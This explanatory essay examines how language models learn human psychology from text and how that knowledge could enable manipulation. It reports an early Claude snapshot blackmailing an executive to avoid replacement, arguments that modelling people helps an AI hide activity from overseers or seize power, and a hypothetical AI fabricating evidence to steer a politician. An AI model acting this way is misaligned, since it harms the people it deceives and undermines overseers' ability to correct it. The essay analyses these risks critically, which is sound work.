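# What AI systems learn about human nature from the internet, and how that knowledge could be misused

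## How a language model learns about people

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models, which their developers first train on a huge amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and then train further to behave as helpful assistants. People wrote most of the training text, and much of it is about themselves and each other, including quarrels, confessions, advertisements, medical questions and novels. By learning to predict this text, a model learns a lot about how people think, feel and decide. It can also draw conclusions about the person typing to it, including about things that person never mentioned.

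Companies, criminals, governments or the systems themselves could use this knowledge against people, by finding their weak points or tailoring messages to them. Whether that happens depends on more than what the models know. Knowledge of people may or may not make a system more influential, just as a perceptive novelist may or may not be good at sales, and an influential system does harm only if someone, or the system itself, uses that influence harmfully.

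### Predicting the next word

In the first stage of training, which developers call pre-training, a language model learns to predict text. It receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. The training software then calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about ten times as large when that probability was one in a thousand as when it was one half. The software repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty across the whole body of text.

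This procedure doesn't refer to people, but knowing about them helps a model predict what they write. A supporter of the government and an opponent would finish the sentence "The new tax will" differently, and so would an accountant writing to clients and a teenager complaining to friends. Any clue to the writer's age, beliefs or purpose therefore improves the guess. Clues to mood help too. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) notes that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and adds that by the same logic models probably represent many other psychological states. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from fiction, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what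 each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know.

Andreas tested the idea in a small experiment. He invented an encyclopedia with three types of author: A-types, who believe one set of statements, B-types, who believe another, and O-types, who believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 short, unlabeled documents, each by a single author. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of documents it had not seen. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type documents, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time, so the information about the author also influenced the output.

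Lists of propositions written by three types of author are very different from the text on the internet. Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or displeased, and it predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Forcing its value up or down changed the tone of the reviews that the network wrote.

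There is also a mathematical reason to expect this. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model's average penalty at any point in a text cannot fall below the uncertainty that remains after reading everything before it. If the statistics of the text stay the same from one position to the next, that uncertainty can only shrink or hold steady as the context grows. A model that predicts as well as possible must therefore sharpen its predictions as it reads, which in a mixed body of text means narrowing down the hidden source. How much it gains depends on the data. A biased coin's past tosses don't help predict the next one, but when a collection mixes several sources and each document comes from only one, the earlier text can reveal a great deal about which source it is. Riechers and colleagues trained small models on artificial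 sequences of both kinds, and the penalties came to match the curves the theory had predicted. They think the same principle largely explains how chatbots home in on their users.

The proof covers only text that resembles the training data, so it does not apply to quite new kinds of conversation. It also does not imply that a model forms a full picture of anyone. A fact about a writer helps with prediction only if it shows in the writing, so politics and schooling are much more useful than blood type, which hardly helps at all.

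### From people in general to one person

A model's general knowledge of people is what it has learned about how humans as a group think and behave. An individual inference is a conclusion it draws about one person that the person did not state. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 experiment with an OpenAI model, observes that the system has only general knowledge when a conversation opens, and that each word the user types then reveals something about them.

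An invented example shows how statistics about a group can become a guess about one person. Suppose that 30% of the people who write on a forum are parents of young children, so the odds that a given writer is one are 3 to 7. Suppose the phrase "after bedtime" is three times as common among these parents as among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability given new evidence, a reader who sees the phrase should multiply the odds by three. The odds become 9 to 7, which is a probability of 9/16, or 56%. A second, independent cue of the same strength raises the odds to 27 to 7, or 79%.

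The last column of the table shows why inferring facts about the writer would help a text predictor. In its hypothetical example, the next word at a certain point in a message is "nursery" 10% of the time when the writer is a parent and 1% of the time when the writer is not.

| Evidence so far | Odds of being a parent | Probability | Best estimate for "nursery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 : 7 | 30% | 3.7% |
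| One cue | 9 : 7 | 56% | 6.1% |
| Two cues | 27 : 7 | 79% | 8.1% |

This calculation uses only population figures to infer something about one person, who has said nothing about children. The result is wrong about one time in five, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the two phrases are independent. If the second phrase tends to appear in the same messages as the first, because both come from talk about evening routines, it adds much less than another factor of three. Nobody programs a language model to do this arithmetic, but Riechers and colleagues argue that a good enough predictor will behave roughly as if it did. Tests on real essays have found that models guess some traits of the writer far better than chance.

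The second stage of training, called post-training, may not stop this. Developers adjust the model to answer as a helpful assistant, so it now produces the assistant's words, not the user's. But Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines a character from material that pre-training has already supplied. Anthropic's study supports them on one point. Its researchers looked for internal patterns corresponding to 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and concluded that the patterns came from pre-training, while post-training changed how readily each became active. An assistant also has an ordinary reason to take account of its user. *Language Models Model Us* points out that an explanation of gravity that suits an eight-year-old would not suit a physics graduate. The inferences that make an answer useful are often the same ones that would help a swindler.

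### Personality scores and correlations

Much of the research describes people by the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits in psychology. They are openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (diligence and self-control), extraversion (energy and sociability), agreeableness (kindness and readiness to cooperate) and neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and low mood). Each trait is a scale, and most people score somewhere in the middle, so "an extravert" is shorthand for someone who scores high on extraversion.

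The scores usually come from questionnaires. For example, *The Role of Personality Traits in Young Adult Fruit and Vegetable Consumption* used a common 60-item form with twelve statements for each trait. Participants rated statements such as "I laugh easily" (extraversion) and "I often feel tense or jittery" (neuroticism) from 1, strongly disagree, to 5, strongly agree, and the researchers averaged the twelve answers for each trait. A language model that estimates someone's Big Five scores from their messages is in effect predicting how that person would have filled in the form.

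Psychologists arrived at these traits by studying how people apply adjectives to themselves and others. They reasoned that people develop words for the differences that matter most in daily life. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) repeated the exercise without respondents, by measuring how similarly language models treat 435 such adjectives. The three largest dimensions matched those from survey data with coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. Neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly. So models much cruder than those of 2026 had already learned a good part of the structure of personality from text alone. *Can AI Understand Human Personality?* (2024) asked newer systems to predict how closely people's answers to different personality questions correlate, and compared them with lay people and experts. A system can apply this general knowledge to an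 individual when a user reveals one trait and it guesses another.

Researchers mostly report the quality of such guesses as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation. Correlations of this size are common. *Can AI Understand Human Personality?* cites an earlier program that estimated personality from written interview answers with average correlations between 0.31 and 0.39.

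A correlation of 0.3 is weak for judging one person. If both estimated and actual scores follow a bell curve, and one picks two people at random, the one with the higher estimated extraversion is more extraverted about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The estimates are more useful for choosing among a million people. Of the tenth with the highest estimates, about 70% will be above average in extraversion. An advertiser can tolerate that error rate, and so can a fraudster who sends messages in bulk.

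### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Research in this area usually defines persuasion broadly, as any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) divides it into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation and coercion as a separate form of influence.

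An insurer's chatbot might talk to a recent widow who is wondering whether to buy life insurance. If it tells her the price, the payout and the likelihood of a claim, it is persuading her rationally. If it has worked out from her messages that she lies awake worrying about her children, and it keeps bringing up the thought of them alone and penniless, it is manipulating her, even if every sentence is true. It is deceiving her if it falsely says that the offer ends at midnight, and coercing her if it says that the company will cancel her house insurance unless she signs.

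Real cases can combine rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Philosophers also do not agree on how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into those that define it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that stops short of coercion, and finds problems with each. If manipulation has to be hidden, nagging and guilt trips do not count, because the victim almost always notices them. A definition that covers any influence on feelings would include graphic warnings about smoking. The definition from El-Sayed and colleagues mainly treats manipulation as bypassing reason, and has the same difficulty distinguishing fair emotional appeals from unfair ones. Two research teams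 can therefore find different amounts of manipulation in the same chat.

Deception has a sharper traditional definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* defines it as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A person can deceive without lying, by staying silent or by making a true statement chosen to mislead. The definition is hard to apply to language models because it depends on the deceiver's intentions and beliefs, and it is disputed whether models have any. Some AI researchers prefer to speak of the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which an observer can at least look for in a model's behaviour.

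Discussions of coercion usually start from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes it this way: the coercer credibly announces that if the other person does a certain thing, the coercer will make doing it worse than not doing it, and the person refrains partly for that reason. The entry excludes mere disapproval and emotional manipulation, so a chatbot that acts hurt when a user wants to log off may be manipulating the user but is not coercing them.

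To measure how much a message changes people's views, experimenters commonly ask them to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, before and after. Suppose people who talk to a chatbot go from an average of 50 to 60, while a control group goes from 50 to 53. The percentage-point effect is the difference between the two shifts, 7 points. It does not mean that 7% of people changed their minds, since everyone may have moved by 7 points, or one person in ten by 70. The effect also depends on the control group. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), the control group read one-sided information cards, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to that reading. This is a stricter test than a comparison with people who were given nothing. The paper also separates efficacy, the change in people, from propensity, how often the model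 uses manipulative tactics, which can be high even when efficacy is low.

### Who could misuse the knowledge

The company that operates the system can misuse this knowledge most directly. It holds the records of past conversations, decides which behavior to reward in training, and may earn more when customers stay longer or spend more. El-Sayed and colleagues note that a chatbot, unlike an advertisement, can adjust its tactics to each reply and influence someone gradually over a long conversation. They also note that humans review very few of these conversations.

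Outsiders can also use a system as a tool. A fraudster might paste in a victim's posts and ask for a message the victim would trust, or a government might have a model write a separate message to each of its critics. Outsiders have less information than the operator, since they see only what they can collect about the target, and they may have to get past the model's refusals.

On the third route, no human intends the harm, because the system pursues an aim that its developers did not give it. *Language Models Model Us* compares such a system to a con artist, who has to know the victim well to stay believable over months. The same fear has led some safety researchers to propose building AI that models humans as little as possible. Anthropic has produced a version of this situation in a test. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing an email assistant at a fictional company,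 read that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time; the released model rarely does so. The model read about the affair in the emails and didn't have to infer it, but it drew on the general knowledge that a married man will make concessions to keep an affair quiet.

Some cases don't fit neatly into any of these routes. If a firm trains a companion app's model to keep people talking, the model may learn to exploit users' loneliness, even though nobody at the firm asked for that and the model has no aim beyond what the training rewarded.

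## The argument that knowledge of people makes an AI system more dangerous

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute called for more work on advanced AI that knows as little about people as possible. Most safety researchers were taking the opposite approach. Nobody can write down everything that people care about, so they usually planned to have a system learn it from what people say, choose and approve of.

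Kumar and Garrabrant use the term "human model" for what a system learns about how people think and judge. A program that accurately predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome contains a human model. That model captures what people approve of with the time and information they have, which can differ from what they would want after thinking it through.

### A plan that looks good

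Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking an advanced AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. The developers are fairly confident, but not certain, that the AI is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data about a fictional city, and then on stranger data to test whether it still works. The AI produces designs that look reasonable, with arguments and statistics to support them. The city must then decide whether to build one.

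Whether reviewers' approval of an AI's plan for a rail line shows that the plan is good depends partly on what the AI knows about the reviewers. If it has learned about tunnels, timetables and costs but nothing about how people assess a proposal, a plan that impresses them probably does so because it is good. An AI that can also predict their reactions might win approval by choosing the route whose drawbacks are hardest to spot in an afternoon's reading. It could do this without any wish to deceive. If it searches for plans that people will approve of, and flawed plans that look good are easier to find than good ones, it will tend to find flawed ones.

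This is a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once someone aims at it directly. Kumar and Garrabrant compare it to an exam. If a student studies past papers instead of the subject, the mark increasingly reflects skill at exams rather than knowledge of the subject.

Some invented figures show how much a review can lose. Suppose that the reviewers always pass 90% of the good designs they see.

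| What the AI has learned | Good designs before review | Bad designs that pass | Good designs among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit only | 50% | 20% | 82% |
| Transit and its reviewers | 50% | 80% | 53% |
| Transit, its reviewers and what passengers need | 90% | 80% | 91% |

When the AI knows only about transit, the review raises the share of good designs from 50% to 82%. Once the AI can predict its reviewers, the same review raises it only to 53%. But an AI that understands people may also know better what passengers need. If 90% of its designs are good, the city is likely to get a better railway than in either other case, even though the review adds almost nothing. The city is then relying on the developers' belief that 90% of the designs are good, and if they are wrong, the review is unlikely to reveal it. The argument therefore concerns the value of checking an AI's work,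 and leaves open whether the work itself gets worse.

Keeping an AI ignorant of people doesn't fully protect human review of its designs. If developers rebuild the AI after each rejection until a design passes, they are selecting for designs that fool reviewers, even though the AI contains no model of a reviewer. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker than the pressure from an AI that does model reviewers, because developers rebuild a system far less often than the system compares possible designs.

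Their argument is strongest where human judgement is the only test. A city can count the passengers on a trial transit line, and a computer can check a mathematical proof, and neither result depends on how convincing the proposal sounded. Advice about a marriage or foreign policy often can't be tested this way. Developers also train chatbots partly on people's approval of their answers, so training favours models that learn what people approve of.

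### From modelling people to manipulating them

Mistakes in building an AI may also do more damage if the AI knows about people. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of a sign error that makes a system pursue the opposite of its intended goal. A puzzle-solving program with this error would produce bad solutions, while a program with an accurate description of what people value could produce whatever people would hate most. The worst outcomes depend on information about people, so a faulty system without that information is less likely to cause them.

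They apply the same reasoning to manipulation. An AI that tries to hide its activity from its overseers, or to talk them out of shutting it down, has to anticipate what they will overlook and how they will react. A good psychological model helps with both. They conclude that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Design space means the range of possible systems, with similar systems near each other. Since much the same knowledge serves for helping people and for exploiting them, a fairly small error in a system's goals could be enough to turn help into exploitation.

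One critic answered with the example of a police data scientist who wants to use old records to predict which crimes detectives will be able to solve. The resulting program would contain some information about what makes a crime hard to solve, but hardly anyone would forbid the project on the grounds that such a program is close to one that plans the perfect crime.

The critic is right that a system can predict behaviour without intending anything. A formula that turns police records into probabilities has no aims and cannot act on the world. A chatbot has more of what a manipulator needs, because it writes to people, receives their replies, and may have been trained with rewards based on how people responded. It lacks only a harmful aim, which could come from a customer, a developer or a flaw in training. How close a system is to manipulating the people it models therefore depends on its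 other parts.

Two years after the essay, Garrabrant restated the claim in a way that largely avoids the objection. He still thought a helpful system might turn into a manipulative one, but he was now more concerned that nobody would be able to tell the two apart. Suppose engineers can partly see what a system is reasoning about. If a physics program starts to reason about its operators, the engineers have a clear warning, since physics doesn't require it. But an assistant has to reason about its users to help them. To catch it manipulating someone, the engineers would have to notice that the purpose of this reasoning had changed, which is much harder than noticing a change of subject.

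### Doing without the knowledge

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who debated the question with Garrabrant, agreed that systems that model people are harder to oversee. But he thought avoiding them was a poor plan, largely because an AI that knew nothing about people would struggle to do many of the things people want.

Any instruction leaves most of what the user wants unsaid. If an AI system could behave in a million different ways, and each yes-or-no fact about what people want ruled out half of those that remained, twenty facts would be enough to narrow them down to one. The system has to guess unless it has these facts, and having them means it already understands people fairly well. Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this. They point out that even a transit system is hard to specify without some knowledge of people, because its passengers are human, and that abstract puzzles contain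 traces of whoever designed them.

A system also learns about people from supervision. A supervisor who comments on how the system reached its results, rather than only grading them, has a better chance of catching bad reasoning early, but those comments contain a lot of information about the supervisor. Shah accepted this point from Garrabrant during their debate and still thought the supervision was worth having. Garrabrant acknowledged that a system that learned to reason without human guidance might do so in an alien way that people would find hard to understand.

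Shah also doubted that keeping an AI system ignorant of people would protect anyone for long. A physics program somewhat smarter than a human would struggle to trick people it knew nothing about. But a vastly more capable one, if it had goals that required resources, would have a reason to study the people who controlled them, and it could learn quickly. He still saw some value in steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which depend mostly on understanding people.

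Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to acquire a human model than one trained on text and video made by people. Today's chatbots learned from human text, so they already have knowledge of people, and removing the psychology textbooks from that text would probably make little difference. But the essay's point about checking still applies, since a convincing answer is weaker evidence of a correct one when it comes from a system that has learned what convinces people.

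### Social manipulation as a route to power

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier described how an AI might use such knowledge on a much larger scale. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, planning, social manipulation, hacking, inventing technology and making money. Social manipulation would help the AI escape human control, gain supporters and steer people's decisions. An AI without a body may also be able to persuade people to do physical tasks for it, such as unlocking a door.

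The AI would not need all six abilities at the start. Bostrom suggests that an AI that was very good at AI research might use that ability to give itself social skills. This is another reason to doubt that a very capable system would stay ignorant of people.

A takeover of this kind might require an AI to stay believable for months, as a con artist does. Maintaining a lie through every later conversation takes more than making it sound plausible once. The deceiver has to keep track of what the listener believes as well as what is true, and foresee which claims the listener will check and with whom.

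Suppose that each exchange carries a 2% chance of exposing a deception. The deception then has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of surviving 50 exchanges and about a 2% chance of surviving 200. If a better understanding of the listener cuts the risk to 0.2% per exchange, those chances rise to about 90% and 67%. These figures are invented, and they treat the exchanges as independent, whereas in real life one suspicious answer makes people examine the next more closely. But they show how an advantage that is barely noticeable in one conversation could decide the outcome over a year. A deceiver can also lower the risk in cruder ways, such as saying little or controlling what the listener can read.

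Companies may develop highly persuasive AI long before any system has plans of its own. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes persuasion as a profitable and natural use for models that are otherwise hard to control, and as easy to train for. An advertiser, for example, can see who bought the product and reward the model for those sales. A preface to the document suggests that systems that are safe in a narrow sense may pose the greater danger, if their persuasive power distorts how people reflect on their own values.

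### How persuasive could an AI become?

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that by June 2026 AI systems had out-persuaded the best-prepared human experts one research team could recruit. The remaining theoretical dispute is whether an AI could go much further and talk ordinary people into things they would firmly resist, such as betraying a friend or handing over their employer's passwords.

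*levels of superpersuasion* ranks how persuasive an AI could be. At the lowest level it is less persuasive than a reasonably good salesman, and at the next it is about as persuasive. Above that it matches the most charismatic people in history, and then does the same with huge numbers of people at once, using a different approach for each. At the next level it has a hypnotic power to make people act out of character, and at the highest it can use words or sounds to make a person's body do anything. The author would be surprised if AI could get beyond personalised charisma on a mass scale.

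The best human persuaders are the main evidence that the middle of the ladder is within reach. Some people have talked others into devoting their lives to a cause, so persuasion that strong must be possible. But the famous cases depended heavily on circumstances. The healer Rasputin gained influence at the Russian court over an isolated empress who believed he could help her sick son, and stronger-willed people who saw what was happening murdered him. Leaders of mass movements have usually had posters and rallies as well as words. These cases show that the right person at the right moment can have enormous influence, but they fall well short of showing that a clever enough speaker could have it over anyone.

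AI systems may also have less room to improve on human ability in persuasion than in mathematics. Humans have been persuading one another, and resisting persuasion, for as long as they have had language, and natural selection has probably favoured those who were good at both.

An AI's means of communication may limit what its intelligence can achieve. *levels of superpersuasion* compares a text-only AI to a superb chess program that is missing half its pieces and would lose to a mediocre player. Human persuaders often succeed because they can offer money, status or company. An AI confined to a chat window has fewer of these to offer, although it can give very good advice, which many people value highly.

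Personal data might make up for some of the limits. A politician gives one speech to the whole crowd, but an AI with access to someone's messages could draft a thousand appeals, predict that person's reaction to each, and send the most promising. The benefit depends on how accurate the predictions are and how much the appeals differ in their effect on that person. Suppose the effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points on the usual 0 to 100 scale of agreement, so that about two thirds of the appeals are within 2 points of the average. The best of a thousand would beat the average by about 6.5 points. If the AI's predictions correlated with the true effects at only 0.3, the appeal it picked would beat the average by about 1.9 points. Writing a hundred drafts instead of a thousand would reduce that gain by less than half a point.

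In this example, better predictions help far more than extra drafts. If the same appeal works best on everybody, knowing the individual doesn't help. *levels of superpersuasion* leans toward this view. Advertisers and religions already adapt their messages to different groups, and its author doubts that tailoring them to each individual would work much better than dividing people into about a hundred types.

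Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who studies misinformation, thinks attention is the main obstacle to AI persuasion. In an interview excerpted in 80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, he points out that the internet already holds more articles on any subject than anyone will read, so a thousand more would make no difference. If AI does have an effect, he expects it to come from personalisation. The philosopher Peter Singer would presumably convince more of his readers if he could answer each one's objections in person. But people often adopt opinions from friends and then pass them on, and an argument that appeals to only one person won't spread.

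Mercier admits that he knows little about language models. His point about attention applies much more strongly to propaganda articles than to a chatbot that people choose to open several times a day. He also accepts that people change their minds when those close to them make the same case for years, as many did about gay marriage. A trusted assistant might have a similar influence over time.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from January 2026, describes a hypothetical politician whose AI has given her excellent advice for a long time. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells her that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining her. Over the following month, a think-tank report, a remark from her chief of staff and a flood of emails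 from constituents all seem to support the accusation, but the AI is behind most of this evidence. When she asks for evidence against the accusation, the AI gives her the weakest arguments available.

These messages don't have to be especially eloquent. The politician believes the AI because it has usually been right, because the people around her trust it too, and because it selects what she reads. She could check everything, but that would take time, and rivals who trusted their AI would move faster. A competing AI might expose the lie if it had the necessary access and an incentive to do so, but she might dismiss the disagreement as one of the mistakes these systems sometimes make.

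A commenter replied that politicians already have technical advisers who exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and that democracies have survived this. The commenter expected AI advisers to be a similar problem unless the world became so hard to follow that leaders had to defer to them on almost everything. The commenter thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for that danger. The author answered that AI would have far more reach than any human adviser, but agreed that it might not need to be very good at persuasion.

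If so, the AI's influence over the politician in this scenario would come mostly from its record of good advice and its control over her inbox. Psychological knowledge, such as what kind of evidence she finds convincing, would also help, but less.

Competing voices also protect people less when persuasion happens in private. When a political campaign buys television advertisements, its opponents see them and can reply. Nobody else sees what a chatbot tells one user, so opponents don't know there is anything to answer.

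In a passage quoted on their site, AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their self-interest. This is a sceptical view that evidence could refute. They complained that in many tests of persuasion the participants had nothing to lose, or at most a small sum such as a £20 bonus. It is much easier to get someone to agree with a statement than to get them to harm themselves.

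*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that events are already proving them wrong. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters most of the time. It also cites several suicides and an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II that followed conversations with chatbots. Neither kind of evidence tests the prediction directly. People risk little by agreeing with a debating opponent. The deaths were the gravest possible consequence, but they don't show whether a trained human would have had less influence, or what would have happened without the chatbot.

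### Four claims to test

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, calls it plausible that the models' vast knowledge of human language and preferences makes them powerful persuaders, or would with the right training. The broader worry about misuse rests on four separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

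1. **Models know a lot about people in general.** A model that does should be able to predict how groups of people answer questions and behave in experiments, including experiments whose results were not in its training data.
2. **Models can read individuals.** From a person's writing, a model should be able to infer facts that the person did not state, and do so more accurately than someone who knew only the averages for the population.
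3. **Reading individuals adds influence.** A message tailored to one person should change that person's mind more than the best message written for everyone. If it doesn't, AI may still be very persuasive, perhaps because people trust it, but its knowledge of the individual won't be the reason.
4. **Systems use this knowledge to manipulate people without being told to.** To show this, researchers would have to find manipulation that neither the user nor the developer had asked for. A fraudster who gives the instructions himself can do harm even if this claim is false.

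## Tests of whether models can predict how people behave

To test how much language models have learned about people in general, researchers compare a model's predictions with what people chose in an experiment, told a pollster or thought after reading a message. Models have predicted group averages well on many of these tests, but they have been much less accurate at predicting individuals.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

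*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message, others read a different message or none, and the effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. The researchers gave GPT-4 the text of each study and a profile of an imaginary participant, with age, sex, education, ethnicity, party and political outlook, and asked it to answer as that person would. They averaged the answers of many imaginary participants in each group to predict the effect. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

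GPT-4 might have remembered the results instead of predicting them. In the revised version of *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4's predictions also correlated highly with the results of those studies. The revised archive covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

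GPT-4 was much less reliable about how large the effects would be. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that it predicted effects about twice as big as the real ones. Predictions can be too big and still correlate highly with the results. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1. Human forecasters exaggerated in the same way, according to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, an account of the study in the German newspaper taz. A campaign could therefore use the model to choose its best message, but the message would achieve less than the model predicted.

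The correlations were lower on a second archive of 15 megastudies, large projects that each compare many interventions, though expert forecasters did about as well as the model there. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes another test, on 319 published field experiments, which take place in ordinary settings. GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies about gender and studies from non-Western countries.

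*The AI interviewer* describes another test, in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments with simulated participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, as when a discount tempts shoppers only if it is about to expire. Tailored persuasion relies on similar knowledge, since its premise is that the same message affects different people differently.

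### A model trained on ten million choices

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model directly on human choices. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, with a full record of what each participant saw and did. The collection, called Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Many of the experiments are simple games, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts.

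The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta makes freely available. They left its existing internal numbers unchanged and added new ones, increasing the total by 0.15%. Training adjusted the new numbers to improve the model's predictions of the human choices, not of the surrounding instructions. *Nature* published the results in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

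Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that differed from those in the collection. They scored it with the −log p penalty that developers use in pre-training, where p is the probability Centaur gave to what each person did. The table converts their average penalties back into probabilities.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
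|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning questions | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur predicted new participants' behaviour better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was possible. It also seems to have learned patterns particular to people, since it predicted human moves in a set of economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's moves with only 35%.

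The results for ordinary Llama are more relevant to what models learn from the internet, because it was not trained on the experiments. It still predicted participants' behavior almost as well as models that psychologists had designed for these tasks. The predictions were easier to make because Llama was given each participant's earlier choices in the same session, and someone who has picked the left-hand machine nine times will probably pick it again.

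Researchers disagree about whether psychologists can learn anything about the mind from Centaur. Binz and colleagues present it as a step toward a unified theory of human cognition. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, called the model "absurd" in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a 2025 news story in *Science*. He and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people commonly manage about seven. They also got it to respond in one millisecond in a reaction-time test.

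Bowers also objects that Centaur explains nothing, even where it predicts well. An analogue clock and a digital clock can show the same time but work differently. His group's reply, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, praises Psych-101 as a resource for testing models. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also question whether predicting behaviour amounts to explaining it.

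This objection matters less for misuse than for psychology, because a swindler who can predict what a victim will do doesn't need a correct theory of why. The digit test is more relevant, because it suggests that Centaur can fail badly on tasks unlike those it trained on, and real attempts at manipulation rarely resemble a slot-machine game. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 mostly covers learning and decision-making, that its participants come largely from rich Western countries, and that it lacks information about individual participants, such as their age and personality.

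Some of these gaps are easy to fill. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. On studies left out of the training data, the best model's predictions were 36% closer to the real distribution of answers. An organisation with its own records of how people respond could presumably improve a model the same way.

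### How personality traits go together

*From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know which psychological traits tend to occur together. It used questionnaires that 816 people in China had completed during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each person, a model received the answers to 20 Big Five questions, such as whether the person has frequent mood swings. Answering as that person, the model then had to fill in nine other questionnaires on subjects including stress, anxiety, resilience and attitudes to risk.

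The researchers then calculated how strongly each pair of scales correlated in the real answers and in each model's answers. The two sets of correlations matched closely. Those in the real data accounted for at least 88% of the variation in the models' correlations, and for 92% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figure was 52% for a program that only measured how similar the questions were in meaning, so the models' results depended on more than that similarity.

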